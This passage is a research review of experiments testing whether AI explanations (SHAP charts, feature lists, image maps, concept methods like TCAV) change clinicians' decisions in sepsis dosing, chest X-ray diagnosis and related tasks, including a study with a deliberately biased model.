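The doctors are equally bad at telling right alerts from wrong ones in every row, so whether the explanations seem to help depends only on the model's accuracy. The example overstates the harm of following a wrong alert when the alert calls for only a quick look at the chart, but it shows why an experiment needs wrong predictions as well as right ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the advice was correct in every case, so anything that made people agree with it more would have improved accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ with wrong advice.

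### Decisions about sepsis treatment

Two experiments with intensive-care clinicians used records that change over time and the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations. Unlike an RNN, it uses information from earlier hours only if the current measurements reflect it.

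Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 clinicians four patient cases from MIMIC-IV. They chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients. Each clinician treated one patient without the model, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart of alternative treatments.

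On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the recommendation with a SHAP chart 0.83 points more useful than the plain recommendation, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But they chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time in all three versions, compared with 33% when they couldn't see the recommendation. With 24 decisions per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

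The clinicians' comments as they thought aloud help explain the result. Seven ignored the model throughout. Twelve adjusted its recommendations, for instance by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by delaying part of the treatment. Three either followed a recommendation completely or overruled it, depending on how sure they were, and only two accepted some part of every recommendation.

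Sometimes the chart gave clinicians a reason to reject the advice. One could not see why low urea nitrogen should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors and decided against the model. Another had assumed that the recommendation depended on central venous pressure, found that the chart didn't include it, and spent extra effort guessing why. On average, clinicians rated the cases as harder when they had the chart of alternatives than when they had no model.

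The SHAP chart explained only part of the model. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 750 states and used SHAP to show why the patient belonged in a particular state. The chart did not explain how the model got from that state to the recommended dose, which was what the puzzled clinicians wanted to understand. Every clinician also saw the four versions in the same order, so practice may have affected the ratings.

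Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured the doses of fluid and vasopressor that each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 patients. For a given patient, the doctor received either no help, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI model's recommendation, or that recommendation with a simple list of important features.

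The recommendation alone moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL per hour from what doctors prescribed without help, and the recommendation with an explanation moved it by 85 mL per hour. The vasopressor dose moved by the same amount with and without an explanation. The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that clinicians' own reports are a doubtful way to judge explanations. They suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone it could, or that the feature list was too basic. Some doctors commented that the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible.

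Neither experiment could measure accuracy, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. The experiments show that explanations can raise clinicians' ratings without changing the treatment they choose, but not whether a different treatment would have been better.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, compared how far healthcare providers moved toward a diagnostic system's advice with and without an explanation. The advice had more impact when it came with an explanation. Researchers usually calculate this weight of advice as the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A doctor who starts at 20%, receives advice of 34% and settles on 27% has a weight of 0.5. The finding differs from the sepsis result, perhaps because doctors are easier to persuade about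 a forecast of a diagnosis than about a dose they prescribe every day. But weight of advice measures only how far people moved toward the advice, whether or not it was right.

### A biased model and chest X-rays

The largest of these experiments did have correct answers, but it used images instead of time series. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some descriptions came with predictions from a standard model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants saw image-based explanations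 with these predictions.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost when shown the biased model (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval allows for a modest benefit, but even its upper end would not make up the full loss. Clinicians' accuracy fell even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

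This result supports Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, although Cinà and colleagues could again reply that it concerns images. A doctor might catch the same bias more easily with "age over 80" at the top of a feature list, but age is also a real risk factor for many diseases, so it could look like a good reason.

A smaller experiment with images, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also found little benefit from explanations. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw maps of the pixels important to those predictions. The gain from the predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain from the maps was not.

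The evidence across medicine is mixed. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But explanations also sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their performance dropped substantially when the advice was wrong.

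An explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right, so *Fool Me Once?* (2024) treats errors in the advice and errors in the explanation as separate factors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to test whether clinicians use the content of an explanation. The researchers made faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions, and did not tell the doctors. If doctors respond the same way to shuffled and real explanations, then having an explanation reassures them regardless of its content. Ten cases would reveal only a large difference, but a trial of attention rankings or concept scores could easily include the same control.

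### Feature maps against concepts

The closest comparison between the two families of explanation did not involve clinicians. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) recruited 180 people from their university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision. The model was an image network, not an RNN, that identified birds in photographs. They randomly assigned the participants to nine groups. Five groups saw maps of the important image regions, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the predictions. One of the three groups given other explanations saw TCAV, the concept method that Mincu and colleagues adapted for patient records.

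Akula and Zhu measured trust by whether people could predict when the network would be right or wrong. *Justified positive trust* is the share of the network's correct answers that a person expected to be correct, and *justified negative trust* is the share of its mistakes that the person expected. Someone who trusts the network blindly would score 100% on positive trust and 0% on negative trust. This is a better measure than asking people how much they trust a model, because they score higher when they spot errors.

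The maps did no better than showing no explanation. TCAV and a method that shows how an image would have to change to get a different answer did significantly better than the maps. People also rated TCAV's usefulness at 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the maps. Ratings of confidence, understandability, accuracy and consistency did not differ significantly between the groups.

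The title of Akula and Zhu's paper is stronger than their experiment supports. They use "attention" for methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad, which calculate scores for parts of an image after training. None of the five methods uses the weights of an attention layer, whereas clinical attention rankings do. The advantage of concepts could also be smaller for patient records, where the features already have names. In addition, the participants did not have to decide on a treatment.

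No published experiment appears to have given clinicians both a feature ranking and a concept-level explanation of the same RNN's predictions and then measured their decisions. The closest is a comparison by Yeo and colleagues, in which four clinicians saw learned concepts and gradient scores for the same predictions. The predictions came from a transformer, and the clinicians stated their preferences without treating any patients.
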